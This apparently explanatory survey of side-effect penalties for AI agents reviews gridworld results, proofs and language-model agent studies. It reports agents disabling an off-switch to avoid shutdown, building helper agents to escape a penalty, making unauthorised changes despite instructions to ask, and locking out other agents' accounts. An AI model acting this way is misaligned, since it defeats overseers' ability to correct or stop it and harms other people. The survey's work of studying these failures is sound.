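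An agent with no penalty usually left the food alone. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline took it. From the starting state, the agent could reach many arrangements of the room that include the dish. Once the person eats, it can reach none of them, and it loses reward as if it had destroyed the food itself. As an invented example, suppose that eating makes 60 of 100 states unreachable, while taking the food away by pushing the dish aside makes 20 unreachable. With a penalty weight of 50, the agent loses 30 if the person eats and 10 if it takes the food away. It earns the same task reward either way, so it takes the food away.

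This is penalty-caused interference, meaning interference that doesn't help with the task and occurs only because the penalty rewards it. The person doesn't want anything the agent needs. In the classification used for the taxis and the ants, this is interference by blocking.

With either inaction baseline, the agent had no such reason, because the person also ate in the imagined room. The 60 states were unreachable from both the current state and the baseline, so the agent incurred no penalty for letting the person eat.

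The starting-state baseline did not cause interference with every measure. Agents with the unreachability penalty left the sushi alone, though *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* says this was arguably "for the wrong reason". Because the belt has moved on, the agent cannot restore the original arrangement even by saving the dish, so it receives the maximum penalty whatever it does. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artefact of the simulation. In a restaurant where the agent could save the dish and put everything back as it was, we should expect an unreachability penalty to make it take the food too.

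### Putting the vase back

An inaction baseline can make an agent undo something useful it has just done, which researchers call offsetting. The Vase test replaces the sushi with a vase that will fall off the end of the belt and break. In a 20-step episode, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. With an inaction baseline and a discounted relative reachability penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

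In the imagined world where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, but in the real world the agent has rescued it. States with a broken vase are still reachable from the real world, but only after a few more steps, so with discounting they count as slightly less reachable than in the imagined world. The agent therefore loses a little reward at every remaining step. It keeps the reward of 50 it has already collected whatever happens to the vase, so it does better by letting the vase break.

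When Krakovna and colleagues removed the discounting and counted only losses in reachability, the agent stopped offsetting. Rescuing the vase incurred no penalty because the agent could still break it later, so no options were lost. When they counted gains as well as losses, the agent put the vase back with or without discounting.

Offsetting can also interfere with a person. If a robot earns a reward for bringing a patient lunch that would not otherwise have arrived, taking the tray away again brings the room closer to the baseline. Naiff and Goel point out that reversing a change long afterwards may do severe harm, because people will have made decisions that depend on the change.

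Some offsetting is desirable, however. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind it, or the wind may knock over a vase in the hall. An inaction baseline treats desirable and undesirable offsetting alike, but Lindner and colleagues distinguish them by the role of the change in the task. Opening the door is only a step towards the shopping, so the robot should reverse it. The vase's survival is a consequence of doing the task, and often the reason for doing it.

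Vika suggests leaving this distinction to the task reward. If the agent earned 1 for every step on which the vase was intact, it would lose more reward by putting the vase back on the belt than it would avoid in penalties. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to stop people from switching it off. This last objection matters most here, because a reward meant to prevent one kind of interference would encourage another.

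### Comparing one action at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to offset. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. After the rescue, the default outcome of doing nothing is a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

Comparing outcomes after only one step would miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing since dropping it. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once from the present state and once from the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in both. The vase breaks only in the simulation from the present state, so the agent is penalized as soon as it drops the vase.

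The outcomes for discounted relative reachability were as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi: takes the food? | Vase: puts it back on the belt? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes |
| Inaction at each step | No | No |

For each penalty, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's real preferences, which the agent never saw. A designer in a new setting would have no such measure to tune against, so the successes are a best case. The failures are stronger evidence, because they occurred at all eight weights. In Sushi, even a tiny penalty can determine which route the agent takes, since the task reward is the same for both.

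The table leaves out a weakness of the stepwise baseline, which is that it can give an agent no incentive to prevent harm its earlier actions set in motion. Vika describes a car that earns a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. Once the car accelerates, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The car is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so letting it happen adds no further penalty, while braking probably would. An inaction baseline would give the car a reason to stop, because it compares the outcome with one in which the car never moved and the pedestrian was unhurt. The robot that leaves the front door open presents the same problem with lower stakes, because it is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door.

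Doing nothing may also be dangerous. On a winding road, a car whose controller stops acting will crash. If that crash is the baseline, the controller receives no penalty for lesser damage that the crash would have caused anyway, such as spilling the passenger's coffee.

### A definition of an interference incentive

Sushi is only an example, and Krakovna admitted to AXRP that for a while she could explain interference only by pointing to it. A general definition came two years later from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. It starts from a default policy, such as doing nothing. Any reward that a designer adds to discourage side effects is an auxiliary reward, and a penalty is simply a negative one. The definition sets the task reward to zero and adds up the auxiliary reward that an agent would collect from the starting state s₀ by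 following a policy π:

W(π) = E[a₀ + γa₁ + γ²a₂ + …],

where a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are the auxiliary rewards at successive steps. An interference incentive exists if some policy has a higher W than the default policy.

The definition assumes that an agent should depart from the default only to do its task. If the agent still earns more by departing once the task reward is removed, the auxiliary reward must be the only reason. The definition includes harmless departures, so saving a dish that would otherwise fall on the floor counts as much as taking it from a diner.

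### Rewarding future tasks

The same paper proposes an auxiliary reward based on the idea that side effects matter because we may want something else from the agent later. An agent that breaks a vase cannot afterwards put flowers in it. The method imagines that, when the present task ends, the agent will receive a new one, which is to reach some randomly chosen state. The auxiliary reward in state s is

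a(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Vᵢ(s) is the discounted value of pursuing that task from s, so it equals γⁿ if the goal is n steps away. D(s) is 1 if the episode ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, so 1 − γ is in effect the chance that the current task ends at any given step.

Without a baseline, this is close to rewarding the agent for power in Turner's sense. For example, suppose there are two states, one with a sandwich on the table and one without. By default, a person eats the sandwich, which nobody can undo. The agent can prevent this at every step, keeping the sandwich on the table. There are two possible future tasks: task 0 needs a sandwich, and task 1 needs an empty table.

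While the sandwich is there, the agent could complete task 0 at once and task 1 after one step, by letting the person eat. Once it is gone, only task 1 is possible. Apart from the reward at the very start, which is the same either way, the totals are

γβF(1) if the person eats, and γβ(F(0) + γF(1)) if the agent keeps the sandwich.

The agent does better by keeping the sandwich whenever F(0) is greater than (1 − γ)F(1). With γ at 0.99, it would let the person eat only if task 1 were at least 100 times as likely as task 0. The threshold is this high because keeping the sandwich delays task 1 by only one step, whereas letting the person eat makes task 0 permanently impossible.

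To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy from the beginning. When a future task arrives, both agents head for the goal, and the real agent gets its reward only once both have reached it. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the discounted reward is γ^max(n, n′). If the reference agent can never complete the task, the real agent gets no reward for it, even if it could complete the task itself.

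In the example, the reference agent has let the person eat, so task 0 no longer counts. If β is 1, γ is 0.99 and the two tasks are equally likely, the totals are:

| | Lets the person eat | Keeps the sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference agent | 0.495 | 0.985 |
| With a reference agent | 0.495 | 0.490 |

Keeping the sandwich now costs the agent a little, because it would reach the empty table one step late.

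### Results in the simulations

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in Sushi and in several simulations of side effects. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In another, a box blocks the way, and the quickest solution is to push it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Some agents calculated the future-task reward exactly. Others used a small neural network to estimate it, and estimation would be necessary in any larger world. The table gives the average number of harmful events per episode at the end of training, when the agents had stopped exploring.

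| Auxiliary reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, estimated, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Future tasks, estimated, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The exact agents took the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. For the agents that estimated the reward, the baseline cut the rate from 0.64 to 0.05. The baseline made no difference in the vase and box rooms, as we would expect, because nothing there moves unless the agent moves it. The experimenters set β as high as they could without spoiling the agent's performance on its task. A designer could follow this rule without already knowing which behaviour is safe.

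Estimation was clearly less reliable than the exact method. The remaining 5 percent of interference probably comes from errors in the estimates, since the exact reward creates no incentive to interfere. In a harder puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the estimating agents still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for agents that had no auxiliary reward. All of these worlds are tiny, and the estimating network had a single hidden layer of 30 units.

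### The proof and its gaps

Krakovna and colleagues proved that the future-task method with a baseline never creates an interference incentive in worlds without chance. Because the larger of n and n′ is at least n′, no task can be worth more to the agent than γ raised to n′. An agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets this maximum for every task at every step, and no other policy can do better.

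The argument fails when chance is involved, because two agents following the default policy may end up in different states. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. Suppose a future task involving the vase is worth 1 if the vase is intact in both the real room and the reference room, ignoring discounting. If the outcomes in the two rooms are independent, an agent that does nothing gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. Keeping the real visitor out raises the average to 0.9, so the agent has an incentive to interfere.

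The incentive disappears if the visitor in the reference room always does what the real visitor would have done. Doing nothing and keeping the visitor out then both earn 0.9. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by using the same random numbers twice. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, since it requires knowing what a particular visitor would have done on a particular day.

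Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, though nobody had turned this idea into a working method when they wrote. The penalty would depend on how much the agent changes the chance of each outcome, so an agent that does nothing would receive no penalty, whatever the visitor did. But an agent could always stop the visitor from breaking the vase and break it itself in 10 percent of runs. If the vase then survived as often as it would have without the agent, comparing survival rates would reveal neither the interference nor the damage.

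A second gap remains even in environments without chance, because people react to what an agent does. Suppose a robot's task is to deliver a sealed parcel, which the recipient will then open. If the robot had done nothing, the parcel would still be sealed at the depot. Opening it is irreversible and rules out future tasks that the reference agent could still complete, so after the delivery the robot can protect its auxiliary reward by stopping the recipient from opening the parcel. The proof doesn't exclude this, because the incentive arises only when the task reward gives the robot a reason to deliver, and the definition of an interference incentive removes that reward. Without it, the robot's best policy is to leave the parcel at the depot, where no recipient can open it, so by the definition there is no interference incentive.

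A stepwise baseline with simulated futures would avoid this problem. The robot would be penalized for the opened parcel when it made the delivery, so it would gain nothing by intervening afterwards. But Krakovna and colleagues advise against applying the baseline step by step, because an agent that has already been penalized for delayed damage has no reason to prevent it.

### Interference that helps with the task

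The definition covers only departures from the default that serve some purpose other than the task, so it leaves out useful interference, which raises the agent's expected reward on its assigned task. The warehouse robot would have no reason to touch the fire door without the reward for parcels. A designer could therefore show that a penalty creates no interference incentive, and the robot could still shut the door.

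Sushi has the same limitation. In the 2018 version, taking the food neither helps nor delays the agent, and in the 2020 version it makes the agent's route longer. The agents with no auxiliary reward never took the food in 2020, so a penalty could at best avoid causing the agent to take it. The Sushi results therefore don't show whether a penalty would restrain an agent that gains from interfering.

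A penalty that gives an agent no reason to interfere may still fail to deter it from interfering. In the Vase test, undiscounted relative reachability did not penalize the agent for taking the vase off the belt, because the agent could always put it back. It also would not penalize the agent for taking a dish of sushi that it could push back onto the belt, even if a hungry person were waiting for the dish. If taking the dish also opened a shortcut to the goal, the agent would have a reason to take it, and the penalty would not discourage it.

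## Whether side-effect penalties stop interference that helps the task

Testing whether a penalty restrains interference that helps the task requires a simulation in which the agent earns more reward by interfering. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes two. In one, a person walks across the agent's path. In the other, the agent can finish its task only by disabling the switch that is about to turn it off. An agent with the paper's penalty, attainable utility preservation, left both the person and the switch alone, but for reasons that would apply to few other rivals.

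### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues start from the possibility that the designer has written the wrong reward. Correcting it later won't help if the agent has already made the right task impossible. A factory robot can come back after going to the wrong place, but if it breaks an expensive machine, a better instruction won't undo the damage. Because nobody knows beforehand what the corrected reward will be, their method is designed to keep the agent able to pursue many different goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

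The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not have to pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility after action a in state s, meaning the most discounted reward the agent could then collect if it pursued that goal. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing, written ∅:

P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The penalty uses absolute values, so a gain counts as much as a loss. Its baseline is stepwise inaction, meaning that the comparison with doing nothing starts again at every step.

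Doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double P, although nothing in the world had changed. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by what the agent could attain if it did nothing:

C(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent's reward becomes

r(s, a) − λ · P(s, a)/C(s),

where r is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. An action that halves every auxiliary value costs the agent λ/2, and one that reduces them all to zero costs it λ.

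The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown, even though a designer rarely minds if an agent becomes more able to do useful things. Suppose people will switch a robot off unless it hides somewhere in the factory. If it does nothing, it will soon be off and unable to achieve any goal. Hiding keeps its auxiliary values high, which is a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it.

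### Five small worlds

The simulations run on small grids, with at most 20 steps per episode. In four of the five, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Options resembles the box test, with a crate that can get stuck in a corner. In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the route, and the agent removes the person by bumping into them. In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. Interference resembles the sushi test, with a pallet moving towards a person. Offset repeats the vase test, so the agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase instead.

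The agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about what the designers wanted. The penalty weight was 0.67 and the discount factor was 0.996. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. The "model-free" agent learned without a model, by trial and error over 6,000 episodes.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
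|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
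| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability counted only losses and compared the present state with the one that would have resulted from inaction since the start. It failed the same two tests as the attainable-utility agents with those features. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it counted gains and used the stepwise baseline. The table is therefore better evidence about these two design choices than about the difference between reachability and attainable utility.

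Only the Damage and Correction environments test interference that helps the agent complete its task. Options and Offset contain no other agent, and in Interference the agent passes even without a penalty because it gains nothing by stopping the pallet.

### The person and the off-switch

In Damage, the agent avoided colliding with the person under every version of the penalty, but it had very little to gain from a collision. If waiting or walking around the person takes two extra steps, discounting reduces the agent's reward by only 0.8 percent, so a small penalty is enough to prevent the collision.

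The agent is penalized for removing the person because its random auxiliary goals reward whole arrangements of the grid, including the person's position. Once the person is gone, the agent can no longer reach any arrangement that includes them, so some of its auxiliary values change. The crate in Options affects the penalty in the same way. If the auxiliary goals ignored people, the agent would not have this reason to go around the person.

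Correction gives the agent a much stronger incentive to interfere, because the agent gets no task reward unless it disables the switch. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail to reach the goal, which is what the planning agent did.

The agents that counted only losses disabled the switch, since staying on reduces none of their auxiliary values. The model-free agent also disabled it. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing an auxiliary goal as well as possible. An agent pursuing almost any goal would disable the switch right after waiting, so disabling it now instead seemed to make little difference.

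Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty for an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount factor. Waiting one step first is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 249, so the unscaled penalty is 1. Comparing with shutdown, the real alternative, would give a penalty of 250. The planning agent avoids this error by simulating doing nothing for the rest of the nine steps, during which the switch turns it off.

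Even the planning agent's success probably depends on the weight, λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and incurs a penalty of λ. If disabling the switch incurs about the same penalty, an agent that does both receives a total of 1 − 2λ. At a weight of 0.67 this is −0.34, so the agent does better by accepting shutdown. By this rough estimate, it would disable the switch at any weight below 0.5. In Turner and colleagues' model-free tests, the agent never reached the goal in any of these worlds when the weight was above 1.

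An off-switch is also an unusual case because it can stop the agent from pursuing any goal. Disabling it therefore changes nearly every auxiliary value, whereas interfering with another robot waiting for the same lift changes far fewer.

### Whose options the penalty measures

The penalty formula adds up only what the agent itself could achieve, so it does not protect a rival whose removal leaves the agent's own options unchanged. Turner and colleagues did not test this inference from the formula. They designed the penalty to keep an agent correctable, and measuring the agent's own options is sensible for that purpose.

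Suppose an agent has ten auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if it does nothing. Removing a rival would raise three of them to 1.5, perhaps because the rival was using the same tools. The average change across the ten goals is (3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.15, so at the paper's weight of 0.67 the penalty is 0.10. If removing the rival brings the agent 0.4 in extra task reward, its net gain is 0.30.

The penalty becomes a better deterrent when the removal affects more of the agent's options. The table keeps the gain from interfering at 0.4:

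| Effect of the removal on the agent's ten goals | Scaled change | Penalty at a weight of 0.67 | Weight needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changes | 0 | 0 | No weight is enough |
| Three rise from 1 to 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Above 2.67 |
| All ten rise from 1 to 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | Above 0.80 |
| All ten fall from 1 to 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.54 | Above 0.50 |

A penalty that counts only losses would be zero in the first three rows, whatever its weight.

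The weight of 2.67 is well above the weight at which the gridworld agents stopped finishing their tasks. That limit is partly an artefact of the gridworlds, where reaching the goal ended the episode and so removed all the agent's other options. A robot that keeps working after each delivery might tolerate a higher weight. Its designer would still have to know how much the robot gains from removing the rival. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it until the robot works could go below 2.67 without noticing.

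Turner and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others, and they found that five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in Options. If the same held between agents, protecting the robot's options would also protect other people's. This is plausible when the robot might break a machine that everybody uses, but much less plausible for rivals, since an agent that removes a competitor often gains options as the competitor loses them. Penalising gains in options as well as losses catches some of these cases, but the penalty is just as large when the agent gains the same options by picking up a useful tool.

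Reversible interference is a further difficulty. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a limit on how much a reversible change can matter to the penalty. Suppose an agent can always get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps. For any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step, the values of the two states then differ by at most

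(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

The warehouse robot can reopen the fire door in one step. If its auxiliary goals ignore the other robot's position, shutting the door changes the value of each goal by at most 1, out of a possible 250. The penalty is therefore tiny, even though reopening the door doesn't make up for the other robot's delay. An agent with administrator rights is in a similar position when it locks out another account, because it can undo the lockout with a command.

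Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask for guidance, especially when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. If the agent in the ten-goal example had to ask whenever the scaled change exceeded 0.1, it would ask before removing the rival, however much it stood to gain, but would still shut the fire door without asking. Under the same rule, an agent in the gridworlds would ask before completing any task, because reaching the goal there gives a scaled change of 1.

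### Helpers that escape the penalty

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent could interfere without incurring the penalty itself, by building a second agent. In the example, a robot is rewarded when any robot reaches a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is for a robot to reach a red button, and the value of that goal depends on how many steps away the red button is. The parts for a second robot lie nearby.

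While it assembles the helper, the first robot can still reach the red button fastest by walking, so the auxiliary value does not change. It then programs the helper to wait for two turns and then act freely. Because of the wait, switching the helper on doesn't affect the first robot's walk either. After that, the first robot does nothing. The stepwise penalty compares its action with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero, even though the helper is free to press the blue button or dismantle a rival.

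Imagining several steps of inaction, as the planning agent did, makes this harder, because the first robot does nothing in both the imagined future and the real one, so the helper cannot tell them apart. Armstrong accepts that the helper is then never completely free, but it may still have more freedom than the first robot, which built it. In one version, the first robot incurs a penalty for coming too close to the red button, because it could then reach the button sooner. The helper can walk right past, provided it never steps on the button and ignores any order to do so. This is a weaker limit than the first robot's, because it restricts what the helper actually does rather than what it is able to do.

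The trick has limits. If the only available legs belong to the first robot, giving them to an independent helper reduces the robot's abilities, and a penalty on losses will count that reduction. *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong's summary of the results, concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. The agent may not need a helper, though. A robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk past the red button without gaining the ability to press it. The penalty is weak because it depends on the agent's possible future actions, which the agent can restrict.

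One reply is to make the assigned task the only auxiliary goal. The penalty would then apply if an agent became better able to do its task by building a powerful helper or removing a rival that stood in its way. But it would also apply if the agent got a faster trolley, and it wouldn't cover a broken vase that had nothing to do with the task. Once the helper was running, the agent could still do nothing and incur no further penalty.

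A software agent can easily build a helper. In Anthropic's experiment with the jammed queue, agents wrote small programs that kept requesting places for them. Those agents were under no side-effect penalty, so the experiment shows that they could build helpers but doesn't show whether they would do so to escape a penalty.

### Rivals that react

Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly to allow for the responses of people and other agents. Its disadvantage is that the agent must foresee harmful responses before it acts. If a software agent cuts a shop's prices and a competitor closes a month later, the closure is by then part of the default, so the penalty can discourage it only if the agent predicted it when cutting the prices. The planning agents had perfect models, and a business competitor is far harder to predict than the person in Damage, who only paced back and forth.

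Even a perfect forecast can mislead if it assumes the agent will do nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot could then consider a jump but not plan its landing. Similarly, if a robot were about to cross a corridor, the forecast would show it stopping in the middle and blocking everyone, so the penalty could discourage a harmless crossing. They recommend developing forecasts in which the agent keeps acting, for instance by following its current policy.

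They also worry more generally about worlds where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. A robot that moves around may alter the weather slightly, which hardly matters unless it causes a hurricane. Similarly, if a robot holds a door for somebody, that person arrives earlier and has a different conversation, and by evening many details of the day have changed. A large penalty weight on all such changes stops the robot from acting, while a small one may fail to prevent serious harm. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it foresees more of the changes.

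The designer could describe the world more coarsely, for example by recording whether people can do their jobs and ignoring where they are standing. This would remove much of the noise, but the designer would again have to decide which effects on people matter.

### Effects that add up

Penalizing each agent separately can miss harm that many agents cause together. Suppose 100 agents take parts from a shared store, and each withdrawal lowers the agent's auxiliary values by 0.5 percent. At a weight of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.003. If a withdrawal earns an agent a reward of 0.01, all 100 will make one, and together they will use up much of the store. The stepwise baseline does not help, because each agent treats the others' withdrawals as part of the default.

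*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that research had studied the side effects of single agents, and that extending it to groups would require a way to identify which agent caused the harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) propose a method for this in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*. Their main example is a warehouse where one robot can carry a large shelf down a narrow corridor without trouble, but people can't get through when several robots do so at once.

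In their method, each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates a joint penalty N for the side effects of all the plans together and divides it among the robots. It works out how low the penalty could have been if only robot i had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf. If that lowest figure is mᵢ, and N* is the largest joint penalty possible, robot i's share is proportional to

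bᵢ = ½(N* + N − mᵢ),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose N and N* are both 10. One robot could have kept the corridor clear by taking a smaller shelf, so its m is 0 and its b is 10. Nothing the second robot could have done would have helped, so its m is 10 and its b is 5. The monitor penalizes the first robot 6.7 and the second 3.3, so the second receives a third of the total penalty for a blockage it could not have prevented.

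Rustagi and Saisubramanian report that their method reduces side effects in simulation and with real robots, but it does not address interference that helps the task. They assume that each robot's task reward depends only on its own position and actions, so no robot can get more reward by moving another out of the way. A robot also reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more task reward than the designer allows. If blocking a person increased the robot's task reward by more than that allowance, the robot would keep doing it.

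### Exploitation that looks like normal use

Almost every task uses up some resource, so a penalty that prevented all resource use would also prevent almost every task. If a designer lowers the penalty's weight until a robot starts work, the robot can then use ordinary amounts of electricity, space and parts, even when someone else needs them more. A penalty based on changes to the robot's own options may penalize taking ten screws from a full box exactly as much as taking ten that a colleague had set aside.

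Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary goals related to the agent's surroundings. If engineers had trained a robot to clean and to handle vases, they could use those tasks as its auxiliary goals, and it would avoid making messes or breaking vases. For a web crawler, a designer might add the goal of serving pages quickly to human readers.

This would give readers only limited protection, because attainable utility measures how well the crawler could serve them if it pursued that goal from now on. A crawler that can stop at any moment keeps almost all of this ability, even while it slows the site all day. The penalty would be large only if crawling caused lasting damage, such as a server failure that the crawler could not repair. To protect readers from the slowdown, the designer would have to count how long they actually wait.

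### The test in SafeLife

At first, all the evidence came from tiny grids. In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied the method to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in the game is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent can create or destroy living cells, and it can disturb a changing pattern just by walking near it.

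The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells did not affect its reward, and the experimenters measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green cells. Because calculating the value of many random goals would have taken too long in such a large world, they trained a neural network to compress each view of the world into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agents trained for about five million steps, or six million in the world with more green cells.

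| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state did better than attainable utility in some of the worlds where nothing moved by itself, but with it the agent usually earned no reward when yellow cells kept appearing. Attainable utility was sensitive to its settings. The penalty's final weight was normally 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

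These results showed that the method could work outside a toy grid without spoiling performance on the task. They provide little evidence about interference, because green cells have no goals and the experiments included no other agent. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from it. The penalty could therefore miss effects on a rival in another building. In his 2022 dissertation, which includes both sets of experiments, Turner says he has no method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

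### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers now study side effects in agents that send emails and edit files. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that, in office work, models made unauthorised changes in 38.8 percent of runs when a request was ambiguous, although their instructions told them to ask first. On the other tasks the average was 8.4 percent. Some agents answered a customer's email as requested but also commented on a linked internal ticket.

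Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5 percent of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9 percent, though they completed similar shares of their tasks. These changes seem to bring the agent little or no benefit, so even a weak penalty might discourage them. The results do not show what an agent would do if an unauthorised change helped it finish its task.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, use a formula close to the earlier penalties but do not retrain the model. At each step, the agent should choose the action with the highest value of

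r(a, s) − e(a, s),

where r is the action's contribution to the task and e is its potential side effects. In practice, language models estimate both. The agent's model first writes three to five safety rules for the task, such as a rule against deleting protected files. It then proposes several plans, combines the better ones and alters the worse ones. GPT-4o ranks the results, and the system stops if every plan breaks the rules.

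On a set of simulated tool-using tasks, this reduced GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22 to 7 percent, while its helpfulness score fell only from 7.6 to 7.3 out of 10. With GPT-3.5, a simple prompt that put safety first achieved the same 7 percent rate and a higher helpfulness score. GPT-4 also judged which behaviour was unsafe. Since a closely related model had ranked the plans, the system may partly have learned to produce behaviour that GPT-4 would rate as safe. All the models tested are now old.

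The approach has an advantage over attainable utility preservation when the agent has rivals, because a language model can predict that locking out a colleague would harm the colleague even if the agent's own options stay the same. But this protects the colleague only if the model identifies that harm and gives it enough weight against the task. Wan and colleagues did not vary how much the agent stood to gain from a harmful action, so their results don't show whether a larger gain would outweigh the estimated harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by using scores from separate overseers and adjusting the penalty weight during use.

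Other developers restrict actions directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls that are hard to reverse. It also describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory.

A rule against irreversible actions might not have prevented the lockouts on Anthropic's shared server, because an agent can easily reverse a lockout it imposed. Removing the agents' permission to change each other's accounts would have prevented the lockouts, however much an agent stood to gain from them.

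## Methods that count the effect on other agents

A penalty on changes to an agent's own options protects a rival only when harming the rival also changes those options. A more direct approach is to include the rival's gains and losses in the agent's reward. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) does this with weights called caring coefficients.

### Caring coefficients

In the basic version, the agent does its task first, and others act only after it has finished. The designer supplies a set of value functions. Each value function V gives the total reward that somebody could expect to collect from a given state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that it is the right one. The set might describe several people, or several guesses about one person. While it works, the agent receives its task reward r multiplied by a coefficient α₁. On its last step, which leaves the world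 in state s′, it receives

α₁r + γα₂F(s′).

F(s′) summarises how well other agents can do from s′, and α₂ sets how much that counts. The agent ignores the others if α₂ is 0 and its own task if α₁ is 0.

F has three versions. The expected version averages V(s′) over the set. The worst-case version takes the lowest V(s′). The no-worse-than-before version averages the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them.

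Suppose a robot can leave a shared workshop in one of three arrangements, and Ann and Ben are equally likely to need it next:

| Arrangement | Ann's V | Ben's V | Expected | Worst case | No worse than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Tools near Ann | 18 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Tools in the middle | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The expected version favours putting the tools near Ann, the worst-case version favours the middle, and the last version favours leaving them alone. Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a small world where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others. With the expected version, the agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it chose the spot that made the furthest agent's walk as short as possible, and with the last version, it put the doll back where it had found it.

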